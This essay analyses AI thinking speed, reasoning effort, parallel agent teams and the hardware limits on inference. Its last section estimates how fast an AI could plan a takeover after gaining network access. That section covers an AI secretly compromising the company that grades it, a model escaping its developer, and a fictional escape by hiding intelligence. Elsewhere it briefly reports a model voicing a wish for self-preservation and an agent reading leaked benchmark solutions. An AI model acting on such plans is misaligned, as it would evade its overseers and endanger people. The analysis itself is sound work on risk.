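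Turning reasoning off may not save an agent time. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared effort settings for eight models. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every setting, the agent called the model an average of 21.5 times with reasoning off and 5.4 times at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much to run with reasoning off. The agent made up for the lack of reasoning by taking more actions, and after each one it had to wait for a result and read a longer history.

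### Keeping the reasoning between steps

How much an agent gains from thinking also depends on whether it can use its earlier thoughts. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores with two harnesses, which are programs that connect the model to the game. The standard harness carried forward only the notes the model chose to write. The Provider Adapter also kept the model's hidden reasoning from one call to the next and condensed the history when it grew too long.

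| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra-high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but the gap is large at every setting. The score more than tripled between low and maximum effort with the standard harness, but effort made almost no difference when the reasoning was kept. In that case, the model did nearly as well with reasoning officially off as at maximum effort.

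OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains a similar result for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game from scratch on each turn. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history became long. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. ARC Prize likewise found that Astra's runs with the Provider Adapter took less than a third as long. Much of the apparent benefit of high effort in the standard harness therefore probably came from solving the same problem again on each turn.

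An estimate of how fast an agent could plan should therefore include what the agent retains as well as its tokens per second. The games are a favourable case, though, because their rules are fixed and they respond to every move at once. The agent soon finds out if it has misunderstood something.

### Overthinking

More thought can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes a combinatorics problem that DeepSeek-R1-32B correctly answered as 220 after 4,000 tokens of reasoning. By 8,000 tokens, its reasoning suggested that it might have counted some cases twice, and its answer had changed to 198. The researchers controlled the length of the reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model would have finished early.

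On 60 AIME problems, the model's accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 46.5% at 4,000 and 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000. Accuracy clearly levelled off, but the final drop equals about half a problem. The best length depended strongly on difficulty. On another set of problems, accuracy peaked at about 1,000 tokens for the easiest and 7,500 for the hardest.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports larger losses on questions designed to invite overthinking. One type mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as reasoning grew longer. When the researchers sampled five DeepSeek R1 replies to each question and ranked them by length, accuracy on questions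 with five distractions fell from 70% for the shortest replies to 30% for the longest.

That comparison holds the question constant, but it doesn't prove that length caused the errors, because a reply that has gone wrong may run longer. The result for Opus 4 is better evidence because the researchers varied how much reasoning they requested. OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly steady in the same test, and ordinary arithmetic benchmarks showed no such decline, so overthinking seems to depend on the weaknesses of particular models. Longer reasoning also led Claude Sonnet 4 to express a wish for self-preservation more often.

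The evidence that longer thinking hurts performance is weaker for current models. When Sun and colleagues raised GPT-5.6-sol from high to extra-high effort on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89. They ran each task only once per setting, and their repeated runs on another benchmark suggest that chance produces reversals at a similar rate. The evidence that extra effort can be wasteful is stronger. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest effort cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

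### Questions without a check

In most of these experiments, a program or an answer key could check whether the model was right. McFadyen and colleagues tested how much it helps models to know this by letting them submit many answers to a question. In one condition, the models learned whether each answer was correct. In the other, they learned only that the system had saved it. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger token budget raised scores by 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 points without it.

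Even the second figure overstates how useful the model would be, because the researchers counted a question as solved if any of the submitted answers was right, while a user would have to know which one to believe. When the researchers counted only the first or the last answer, the scores without feedback fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then moved away from it.

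HealthBench is also the benchmark on which using 600 times as many tokens barely improved scores. It tests medical advice, which the researchers graded against physicians' criteria, so it depends more on judgement than a mathematics problem does. The grading could partly explain why scores barely rose, and McFadyen and colleagues caution that other ways of using the extra tokens might work better.

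*InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of how well agents organise scattered information, shows the same difficulty in choosing between answers. Combining three runs of GPT-5.6 Terra by consensus or majority vote changed the average score by half a point at most. Using the reference answer to pick the best of the three added 4.5 points, so the runs included better answers that voting failed to select. High effort did not help either, but it used only 12% more tokens, so this was a weak test of longer thinking.

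A check can also make longer thinking look more productive than it is. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, an agent could find the official solution in the project's history. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-sol read it on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. After they removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. An agent planning something new has no official solution to find, and there is usually no known answer to check a strategic conclusion against.

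### When to stop

A system that has to decide how long to think should continue while the expected gain from further thought exceeds the cost of the delay. If accuracy follows the logarithmic rule, it is possible to work out the stopping point. Let V be the value of a right answer, a the gain in accuracy per tenfold increase in tokens, r the tokens per second and c the cost of each second of delay. After t seconds of thinking, the expected net value is

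V · (a · log₁₀(r · t) + b) − c · t

This is greatest when t = a · V / (c · ln 10), or about 0.43 · a · V / c.

If a right answer is worth $1,000 and each tenfold increase in thinking time adds ten percentage points to the chance of getting one, the system should think for about 78 minutes when delay costs $33.54 an hour, but only 26 seconds when delay costs $100 a minute. The hourly figure is the average US wage, which Sun and colleagues used to price a user's waiting time. In one of their comparisons, waiting made up more than 80% of the total cost at every setting, and token charges made up the rest.

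As long as the logarithmic rule holds and tokens are cheap compared with delay, the best thinking time does not depend on the speed r. A model ten times as fast should think for the same amount of clock time, write ten times as many tokens and gain another ten points of accuracy. A faster model finishes earlier only when more thinking has stopped helping, or when it can recognise a right answer and stop.

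The rule is hard to apply because the system has to predict the gain in advance. When Sun and colleagues let models choose their own effort from the description of a task, the models did no better than a random choice. A cruder method tried each task at the lowest effort and moved to the highest only if the first attempt failed a check. Its success rate matched or beat that of constant top effort for every model and benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, it raised GPT-5.6-sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17%. The method works only if there is a reliable way to check the first attempt.

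### The price of being right

Suppose a person needs an hour to reach a difficult judgement. A model that generates a token every hundredth of a second and answers in 200 tokens takes two seconds, which is 1,800 times as fast. If it deliberates for 10,000 tokens, it is 36 times as fast. At 100,000 tokens it is 3.6 times as fast, and at 360,000 it also takes an hour.

If somebody can check the answer, the model can keep most of its speed advantage. It can try the two-second answer first, run several copies at once, and stop as soon as one succeeds. Without a check, it has to commit to the longer deliberation with no way to establish whether the short one would have been enough, or whether the extra time improved the answer. A model that must be right on a hard question that nobody can check therefore gives up much of its speed advantage, and may still be wrong. People can't check such answers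 either, so this doesn't make their judgement better than the model's. A model that can tolerate mistakes loses much less, since on tasks like HealthBench its quick answer is about as good as its slow one.

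## How fast models think by the clock

The estimates so far assume that a model produces a token every hundredth of a second, which looks slow for a machine whose clock ticks about a billion times a second. People often ignore tokens and argue from the speed gap between chips and neurons, which Bostrom described, that an AI should think ten million times as fast as a person. At that ratio, it would do nearly four months of human thinking in one second.

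### Why the clock is the wrong measure

The researcher Ege Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, objected that a chip does almost nothing useful in a single tick. On Nvidia's A100, fetching data from the nearest store of memory takes about 30 ticks, and fetching it from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. Most of the work in a forward pass consists of multiplying matrices, which are large grids of numbers. Even the smallest such multiplication takes 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks, and one large enough to keep most of the chip's circuits busy takes about 100 microseconds. Erdil assumed a model with about 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that have to happen in order:

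100 layers × 2 multiplications × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token

This gives 50 tokens a second. Each token takes about 28 million ticks of the A100's clock, which cancels out the supposed ten-million-fold advantage.

The 100 microseconds is the weak figure in this calculation because it describes a chip being used efficiently. A provider who cares more about speed than cost can accept smaller multiplications and idle circuits. At 4.5 microseconds each, the same 200 multiplications would take 0.9 milliseconds, which gives about 1,100 tokens a second. Erdil treated 20 milliseconds per token as the minimum, but commercial services have since gone well below it. His main point still holds, because even 1,100 tokens a second is about a million times slower than the chip's clock.

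Erdil also compared amounts of arithmetic. By one estimate, the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, about as many as Nvidia's H100 chip, but uses 20 watts instead of 700. A language model of 2024 needed between 10¹¹ and 10¹² operations per token, so at the brain's rate it could have produced 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. He therefore saw no meaningful sense in which the models of the time thought faster than people. He preferred to compare the total arithmetic of all AI systems with that of all humans, and put the human total at 8 × 10²⁴ operations a second. A commenter objected that the brain figure is a guess about internal activity, whereas a chip's rating measures results a user can get. Total arithmetic also measures throughput, not the serial speed needed for a plan whose steps depend on each other.

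Another commenter doubted that anyone still inferred thinking speed from clock speed. Erdil gave the example of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had made that inference in a 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. As Erdil recalled, Yudkowsky argued that processors would outpace brains once somebody found the right program to run on them.

An engineer who works on inference chips gave the most ambitious reply. He pointed out that the brain has separate hardware for every connection, all working at once at about a thousand steps a second, while an H100 reuses about 560,000 multipliers for billions of connections. A machine with one multiplier for each of the 175 billion connections he attributed to GPT-3.5 could run one to two million times as fast as the brain, but it would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100.

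Erdil answered that the speed of light would be an obstacle. With 10¹⁵ multipliers, a single chip would cover about two square kilometres, and a signal can cross one kilometre only 300,000 times a second. The engineer replied that designers would use perhaps 10,000 linked chips with separate clocks, and would feed in new data before the previous data had come out the other end. That keeps all the multipliers busy, but as Erdil said, a token still can't be finished until its signals have travelled the whole distance. The engineer conceded that nobody was likely to build the machine, because slower systems that share their hardware earn more for the same silicon and power.

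A third commenter compared the heat given off by a desktop processor, about 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre, with that given off by the brain, about a hundredth of a watt. Chip designers have usually used extra power to gain speed, so the commenter argued that the brain's computation could run many times faster in silicon. Somebody would first have to work out what that computation is, which is a major requirement.

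In the most useful reply, a commenter gave up the clock argument and defended a smaller claim, that AI systems will eventually think and act ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. The commenter imagined an AI founding a company and looking up tax law, drafting job advertisements and redesigning its product at that speed, except when it had to wait for people. Erdil thought something like this might come true, but through greater throughput or better software.

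In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2025) started from a demonstration in which a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) ran at 1,500 tokens a second and finished a programming task in 1.5 seconds. He listed ways to shorten this, such as compressing the chain of thought, fusing several layers into one, or building a chip with the trained weights permanently wired in. He guessed that all of them together might cut the time to 10 milliseconds, a 150-fold speedup. Nobody has combined all these improvements, and several would probably reduce accuracy. Gwern doubted that anyone would need whole programs that quickly, but he pointed out that small advantages in speed can decide a contest. For example, a robot hand with a fast camera can win every round of rock-paper-scissors because it sees what the opponent is about to throw.

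### Where the milliseconds go

Erdil (2025) later replaced his rough sum with a detailed model in *Inference economics of language models*. He calculated how fast a given language model can run on given chips at a given cost per token, and compared the predictions with the speeds of commercial services. A summary of the same title from Epoch AI, the research organisation where he did this work, divides the time for a forward pass into four parts.

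The table applies the division to an example model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, running on eight H100s and writing one token for one user. Each parameter takes up two bytes, so the model takes up 140 gigabytes. The chips split every layer among them and have to exchange results twice per layer, or 160 times per token.

| Part | Calculation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 140 billion operations at 8 × 10¹⁵ a second | 0.02 ms |
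| Memory reads | 140 gigabytes at 8 × 3.3 terabytes a second | 5.3 ms |
| Network transfer | 160 exchanges of 20 kilobytes at about 330 gigabytes a second | 0.01 ms |
| Fixed latency | 160 exchanges with a minimum delay of 30 microseconds | 4.8 ms |

The total is about 10 milliseconds, or roughly 100 tokens a second, and the arithmetic accounts for almost none of it. The chips spend half the time fetching the model's weights from memory and most of the other half on the fixed latency, the delay that any exchange between chips involves even if they send a single byte. (Epoch AI's model also allows some of these parts to overlap, which a plain sum does not.)

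Once the chips have fetched the weights, they can use them for other users' tokens in the same pass. With 100 users, the time needed rises to about 1.8 milliseconds for arithmetic and 1 millisecond for network transfer, while the other two parts take as long as before. Each user gets about 78 tokens a second instead of 99, but the chips produce 7,800 a second in total. This calculation ignores the cache that each conversation needs, which also takes time to read. It still explains why providers serve many people at once and why faster service costs more per token.

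Fixed latency limits how much adding chips helps. Sixteen chips would halve the time for memory reads to about 2.7 milliseconds, but even if the fixed latency stayed at 4.8 milliseconds, the speed would rise only to about 133 tokens a second. With that latency, no number of chips could raise it above 208. Epoch AI notes that without latency, a provider could quadruple the speed each time it doubled the cost per token, and it regards latency as a main reason services aren't much faster.

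Epoch AI also gives two rules of thumb, for models that use all their parameters on every token. Speed falls with the square root of the number of parameters, N, and rises with the cube root of the memory bandwidth, B, which is the rate at which each chip reads its memory:

speed ∝ B^(1/3) / N^(1/2)

If a model runs at 100 tokens a second, one four times as large will run at about 50. Chips with eight times the bandwidth would bring the larger model up to 100. The rules are good only for order-of-magnitude comparisons.

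The cube root comes from a tradeoff in how many chips to use. More chips read the weights sooner but take longer to coordinate. Suppose n chips share the reading and the coordination delay grows with the square root of n. The time per token is then N/(nB) + k√n, for some constant k. With the best choice of n, this time is proportional to the cube root of N/B. Larger models also tend to have more layers, and each layer adds delay, which pushes the exponent on N from a third towards a half.

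Speculative decoding reduces the time a large model takes to generate text. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, since it can process existing tokens in parallel. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it would not have produced, then supplies the next one itself. For example, suppose the large model needs 10 milliseconds per pass and the small one drafts four tokens in 4 milliseconds. If each round yields three usable tokens on average, a token takes about 4.7 milliseconds instead of 10. Epoch AI estimates that the technique can make generation up to twice as fast, with no loss of quality and no extra cost. The speedup depends on how predictable the text is, so a routine email should gain more than an unusual argument.

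Another approach is to put the memory on the same chip as the processors. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the usual kind of AI chip, keeps the weights in separate memory beside the processor. Cerebras makes a chip the size of a whole silicon wafer, the disc that manufacturers normally cut into many chips. According to *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026), on the company's website, each wafer has 44 gigabytes of memory in the same silicon as its processors, so the weights never have to leave the chip. The 140-gigabyte model above would need four wafers, with each token's computation passing from one to the next.

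### The speeds companies sell

In August 2026, OpenAI began offering a few customers its model GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) gives the speed as up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times that of the standard service, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens a second. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a newsletter article, lists 52.8 tokens a second for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Erdil's figure of 50 is therefore still about right for standard service, more than two and a half years later.

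Models can also run faster without special chips. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) describes a service on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs that generates tokens up to eight times as fast as the standard one. OpenAI launched it at the end of September for a more capable model than Sol. A Chinese news report on the launch, *最高每秒 300 个词元* (IT之家, 2026), gives a speed of up to 300 tokens a second in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, and a price for developers of $300 per million output tokens. An hour of uninterrupted output at that speed and price would cost $324.

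Cheaper and smaller speed-ups are also available. The paid "fast mode" for Claude Fable 5.2 runs up to 2.5 times as fast as the standard service and costs $80 per million output tokens instead of $40, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. OpenAI also offers GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 2.5 times the standard speed, according to its *Fast mode for API Customers*. Both services deliver the same deliberation sooner, and are unrelated to the fast mode of reasoning.

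Providers can shorten an answer without raising the token speed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, claims better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens.

Tokens per second also leaves out the wait before an answer begins. The newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* lists 108 seconds to the first token for Claude Fable 5, an earlier model that always reasons before it replies. In Er's comparison, Sol Ultrafast runs 11 times as fast as Fable 5, which implies about 68 tokens a second for Fable 5. At that rate, Fable 5 could generate about 7,000 tokens of reasoning in 108 seconds.

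Cerebras ran both models on all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Er reports that Sol Ultrafast finished in 11 hours and 11 minutes and Fable 5 in 78 hours and 27 minutes, with comparable accuracy. Sol Ultrafast averaged one question every 16 seconds, and Fable 5 one every 113 seconds. Sol Ultrafast was thus about 7 times as fast, well short of the 11-fold difference in token speeds, though the two models may also have written different amounts of text.

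### How these speeds compare with people's

A person speaking at 150 words a minute produces a little over 3 tokens a second. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), by the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, estimates that human behaviour in general conveys about 10 bits of information a second, where one bit settles one yes-or-no question. For example, a skilled typist strikes about ten keys a second, and each letter adds only about one bit because English is so predictable, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. A token has about four letters, so it carries about 4 bits.

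| Service | Tokens per second | Multiple of speech (3 tokens a second) | Multiple of 10 bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, standard | 53 | 18 | 21 |
| GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast | 300 | 100 | 120 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast | 750 | 250 | 300 |

Speech at 3 tokens a second carries about 12 bits a second, so the two sets of ratios agree because they measure nearly the same thing. Even the largest ratio is far below the ten thousand in Bostrom's example of a speed superintelligence.

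These figures are poor measures of thinking speed, though, because a token isn't a thought. The table compares a model's working notes with a person's speech, since both human figures measure only a person's output. A chess player may think for ten minutes and then announce a move in two words. Most of a reasoning model's tokens are working notes, which correspond to those ten minutes of thinking.

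How much faster a model completes a whole task than a person does varies enormously from task to task. GPT-5.5, answering without written reasoning, got about half of the questions right that would take a person three minutes each. If a one-token answer takes 20 milliseconds and the time to read the question is negligible, the model is 9,000 times as fast as the person on the questions it gets right. If a judgement takes a person an hour and the model 360,000 tokens, a standard service at 50 tokens a second needs two hours, twice as long as the person. Sol Ultrafast would need eight minutes.

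A commenter on Erdil's post added that a system that can't solve a problem at all is neither faster nor slower than a person who can. Erdil gave the example of chess in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue played about as well as the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but needed a supercomputer. Programs on ordinary computers could match the best players only with vastly more time per move. He also said that anyone who calls GPT-4 a faster thinker than a person because it writes faster should call a pocket calculator a faster thinker than GPT-4. GPT-4 took longer per token than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, but he considered it faster on any task of some difficulty.

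### Why the whole job speeds up less than the model

A faster model shortens only the part of a job that consists of generating tokens. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl made the general point about parallel computers in 1967. In the form now known as Amdahl's law, if a share s of the original time cannot be shortened and the rest becomes k times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 / (s + (1 − s) / k)

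times as fast. However large k gets, the gain can't exceed 1/s.

Er reports a result that fits this pattern: on GDP-Val, a benchmark of professional work such as legal briefs and financial models, Sol Ultrafast finished 5.6 times as fast as standard Sol. If it generated tokens 14 times as fast, the formula implies that about 12% of the original time went on something else, presumably running tools and loading files. In the faster run, that work would have taken up nearly two thirds of the total time. Even a model that generated tokens instantly would have finished less than nine times as fast as standard Sol. The true share could be somewhat different, because 14 is the maximum speedup and Cerebras ran the test itself.

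The same formula applies to running many copies, with k as the number of copies and s as the share of the work that has to happen in order. Suppose that a job would take one copy 1,000 hours and that 5% of it is serial. A thousand copies need 50 hours for the serial part and 57 minutes for everything else:

1 / (0.05 + 0.95 / 1,000) ≈ 19.6

A thousand copies therefore finish about 20 times as fast as one. A hundred copies finish 16.8 times as fast, in about sixty hours, so adding another 900 saves less than nine hours.

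A hundred copies running at ten times the normal speed have the same throughput as a thousand normal ones, but they would finish the job in 6 hours instead of 51, because the extra speed also shortens the serial part. For a plan with long chains of dependent steps, a company with fixed throughput would get its answer sooner from a few fast copies than from many normal ones, provided the steps consist of thinking rather than waiting.

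Amdahl's law also leaves out the time that copies spend coordinating, which a single copy would not need. They have to divide the work, avoid doing it twice and notice when one copy's result changes what the others should do.

### A thousand agents and Fermat's Last Theorem

The most informative public test of a large team of AI agents is a project to formalise a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing the proof in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, and mathematicians have long wanted to formalise it. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that its Claude agents had done this in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems on the way.

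*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes how the company repeated the task with 1,000 agents. The September team had dozens of agents, and the larger team worked without the researcher who had directed them or the platform designed for the purpose. Each agent worked on its own virtual machine without internet access, and all shared a code repository and an ordinary database. One agent led and the other 999 helped. They received 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas (smaller results) that the first team had already proved. They finished in 28.7 hours.

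iXBT's *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), a Russian news report, follows the run in more detail. In the first ten minutes the lead agent set up five database tables for assignments, plans, notes, subtasks and finished work. It divided the helpers into groups of 16 or 17. After about 27 minutes they had proved three statements and judged 47 others too hard for the time they had. The lead postponed those 47 and moved nearly everyone to the remaining ten, which took about 70 minutes. Over time, the helpers began to create subtasks and claim them without waiting for instructions.

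The hardest statement was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, on which Wiles's proof relies. One agent had put the chance of finishing it at less than 1%. Once the team had proved most of the other statements, the lead assigned about 750 helpers to it. They broke it into 2,418 subtasks, in a tree up to ten levels deep, and completed it after 28.4 hours. Lean confirmed the whole theorem 18 minutes later.

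The second run took about a ninth of the time of the first, but its larger team explains only part of the difference. According to Martin and colleagues, the first run used about 6 billion output tokens and the second a third as many. The second run probably used fewer tokens partly because of the newer model and the 47 lemmas. It also produced tokens about three times as fast (some 19,400 a second across all agents, against 6,300), with more than ten times as many agents.

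Each of the thousand agents averaged only 19 tokens a second, well below the usual 50 or so. They probably spent much of the run waiting for Lean to check their work or for results from other agents. When Martin and colleagues put teams of 100 agents on a single shared machine, they had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

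Even so, the gain from parallel work was large. A single copy writing 50 tokens a second without a pause would need 463 days to produce 2 billion tokens, so the team was nearly 400 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, this speedup corresponds to less than 0.2% of the work being serial. The comparison somewhat overstates the gain, since a lone agent would not have had to coordinate with others and might have needed fewer tokens. Even at 750 tokens a second, a single copy would have taken a month.

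Few tasks are as easy to split among agents as this proof, which is partly why Martin and colleagues chose it. The agents started with a list of milestones that mathematicians already knew to be true. A helper that needed a lemma could assume it and continue while another helper proved it. Lean checked each result, so the agents didn't have to rely on each other's unchecked work. An agent planning against an opponent can't safely build ten further steps on a guess about how the opponent will respond, because no program can confirm the guess before the agent acts.

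### How many copies the chips allow

Larger teams already exist. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*, citing *The Guardian*, reports that OpenAI used 10,000 AI systems and $15 million in September 2026 on part of another famous mathematical problem. The Fermat run was much cheaper. Its 2 billion output tokens would cost $80,000 at Claude Fable 5.2's list price, although the agents must also have read a great deal of text, which Anthropic charges for separately.

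Erdil's figures allow a rough estimate of how many copies of a model could run at once. Suppose a company devotes a million H100s to one model and gets a tenth of their rated arithmetic out of them. If a token takes 10¹² operations, each chip produces 100 tokens a second, so the million chips can run two million copies at 50 tokens a second each. At 10¹¹ operations per token, they can run 20 million. By Erdil's other measure, the same chips do about as much arithmetic as a million human brains. The largest models of 2026 may need more operations per token than those of 2024, which would reduce the number of copies.

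The company can't have the largest number of copies and the highest speed at the same time. If it ran every copy at 300 tokens a second, it could run only about 330,000 copies instead of two million, even with no loss of efficiency. The actual number would be lower, because fast service spreads each reading of the weights over fewer users. A scenario such as *AI 2027*, which gives both a number of copies and a speed, therefore has to assume enough chips to run that many copies at that speed.

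The fastest hardware is also scarce. OpenAI at first restricted Sol Ultrafast to selected customers and said it would extend access as capacity grew. The engineer who replied to Erdil concluded that if high speed requires special chips, a model that escapes from its developer will be slow unless it finds such chips elsewhere. A copy of Sol that moved from Cerebras wafers to the hardware behind the standard service would drop from 750 tokens a second to about 54, and a plan that took an hour to think through would take about 14 hours.

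## From network access to a strategic conclusion

An AI's decision to act against people after going online is easier to time as five steps. The system gathers information, forms a view of its own situation, lists its options, predicts how others would respond to each one, and chooses. Its situation includes which computers it runs on, who can switch it off and whether somebody is testing it. A model can list options from what it already knows, but the other steps depend on facts about the present that it may not have. The idea that an AI could go online and decide within minutes, as the robot Ultron does in the 2015 *Avengers* film, treats all five steps as a single event.

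### What the network adds

A model that has never been online has still learned a great deal of history, law, psychology and computer security from its training text, which also includes decades of writing about how an AI might seize power. It has no information about events after its training ended or the current state of a particular server or company, and little about obscure matters. Network access helps fill these gaps and also lets an agent try things and see what happens.

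How much of the web could an agent read in an hour? Models read faster than they write, because they process a prompt in parallel. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example needs about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token, and its eight H100 chips can do 8 × 10¹⁵ a second. If the chips achieve 40% of their rated speed, they can read

0.4 × 8 × 10¹⁵ / (1.4 × 10¹¹) ≈ 23,000 tokens a second

or about 82 million tokens in an hour. That is some 600 books of 100,000 words each.

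Web pages load more slowly than this. If a page has 1,500 tokens of text and takes two seconds to load, an agent that opens pages one at a time gets through 1,800 an hour, and its chips are idle about 97% of the time. To keep the chips busy, the agent would have to load about 30 pages at once, and it would then read about 55,000 pages an hour. Google says its index covers hundreds of billions of pages, so an hour's reading would cover less than a millionth of the web. A thousand such agents on 8,000 chips would cover less than 0.03%.

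So an agent can't "read the internet" in an hour. Training a model on web text comes much closer. FineWeb, a public dataset made for this purpose, contains about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 180,000 times as many as the agent could read in an hour.

Most of the web is irrelevant to any one decision, and a few hundred well-chosen pages may be enough. The amount of text a model can process at once is a tighter limit, at around a million tokens for several leading models. An agent that reads more than this has to work from notes, and it may leave out a detail that later matters.

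### A time budget

Suppose an agent opens 200 pages and writes 100,000 tokens of deliberation. The split between the steps below is illustrative. The two speeds are roughly those of a standard service and the fastest commercial service.

| Step | Tokens | At 50 tokens a second | At 750 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take notes on 200 pages | 20,000 | 6 min 40 s | 27 s |
| Form a view of its own situation | 10,000 | 3 min 20 s | 13 s |
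| List options | 10,000 | 3 min 20 s | 13 s |
| Predict responses | 50,000 | 16 min 40 s | 1 min 7 s |
| Choose | 10,000 | 3 min 20 s | 13 s |
| All deliberation | 100,000 | 33 min 20 s | 2 min 13 s |

Loading the pages one at a time adds 6 minutes 40 seconds in both cases, for totals of 40 minutes and about 9 minutes. An AI could therefore reach some conclusion "within minutes", at least on fast hardware. The quality of that conclusion would depend mostly on the fourth step.

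Suppose the agent has five options, and four other parties (say, its developer, a cloud company, a government and a rival AI) could each respond in three ways. That makes twelve responses to each option, or 60 cases. At 800 tokens per case, looking just one move ahead uses nearly all of the 50,000 tokens. If the agent then considers three replies of its own to each response, and the same twelve responses to each reply, there are 2,160 more cases. They take 1.7 million tokens, which is nearly ten hours at the standard speed and 38 minutes at the fast one. A third round takes 62 million tokens, which is two weeks at the standard speed and 23 hours at the fast one.

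A sensible planner would drop most of these cases early, and many copies could divide up the rest, so time isn't the main obstacle. Errors are harder to get rid of. If each prediction independently has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 51% for a plan that relies on three predictions and 11% for one that relies on ten. A faster model improves these odds only if longer thought makes each prediction more accurate, and the experiments on questions without a check gave little reason to count on that.

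### The general conclusion and the particular plan

A model can reach one strategic conclusion almost immediately. Whatever a system is trying to achieve, it will usually do better with more money and computing power, and with nobody able to stop it. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. The idea appears many times in models' training text, and a model can state it in about 30 tokens, which takes less than a second.

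The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives a version of this argument for current systems. If an AI faces a hard enough task, its best option may be to take over the process that grades it. If people would object, it may do better to secretly compromise the whole company, and it might then seize more to protect what it has. Mowshowitz says this escalation could stop if the AI gets its reward and doesn't care about anything further, if it decides the risks are too high, or if people notice while they can still reverse the damage.

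A model could write out that whole chain of reasoning in a few seconds, but every "if" in it depends on facts about a particular organisation, and few companies publish such details. For example, whether a copy of the model would keep running for a week on a rented server depends on how soon somebody questions an unusual bill.

An agent could find out some of these facts by experiment. But each test takes as long as the outside world takes to respond, and it may give the agent away. Defenders also learn from failed attempts. The agent can therefore act within minutes on a less reliable, untested plan, or spend days testing the plan and risk discovery.

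### Inferring a lot from very little

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is the best-known argument that a powerful mind would need far less data than this. In a world where people are much cleverer than in ours, stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second. After about a month and a half, the changes have encoded 4,194,304 bits, which form a single picture of a place with unfamiliar physics. The next picture comes ten years later. By the fifth picture, physicists have a theory that predicts almost exactly what they see.

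Much later, people work out that they are living in a simulation, and that its makers, who are not very intelligent, are trying to teach them the word "rock". They hide their own intelligence, persuade the makers to give them internet access, and get somebody outside to mix the contents of some vials, which produces their first machine. The escape takes three days for the makers and half a billion years for the people inside.

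Yudkowsky meant the simulated people to stand for an AI and their makers to stand for us. He argued that even Einstein fell far short of making full use of his evidence. He wrote that a superintelligence with a webcam would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame of a falling apple. His reasoning starts from the fact that one bit of evidence can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Twenty bits could therefore single out one possibility among a million equally likely ones, and a photograph contains millions of bits.

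That limit describes a reasoner with infinite computing power, which could check every possible hypothesis against the data, so we can't infer from it what a machine could do in an hour. Yudkowsky himself said he would bet, though not at extreme odds, that no mind will ever come close to the limit.

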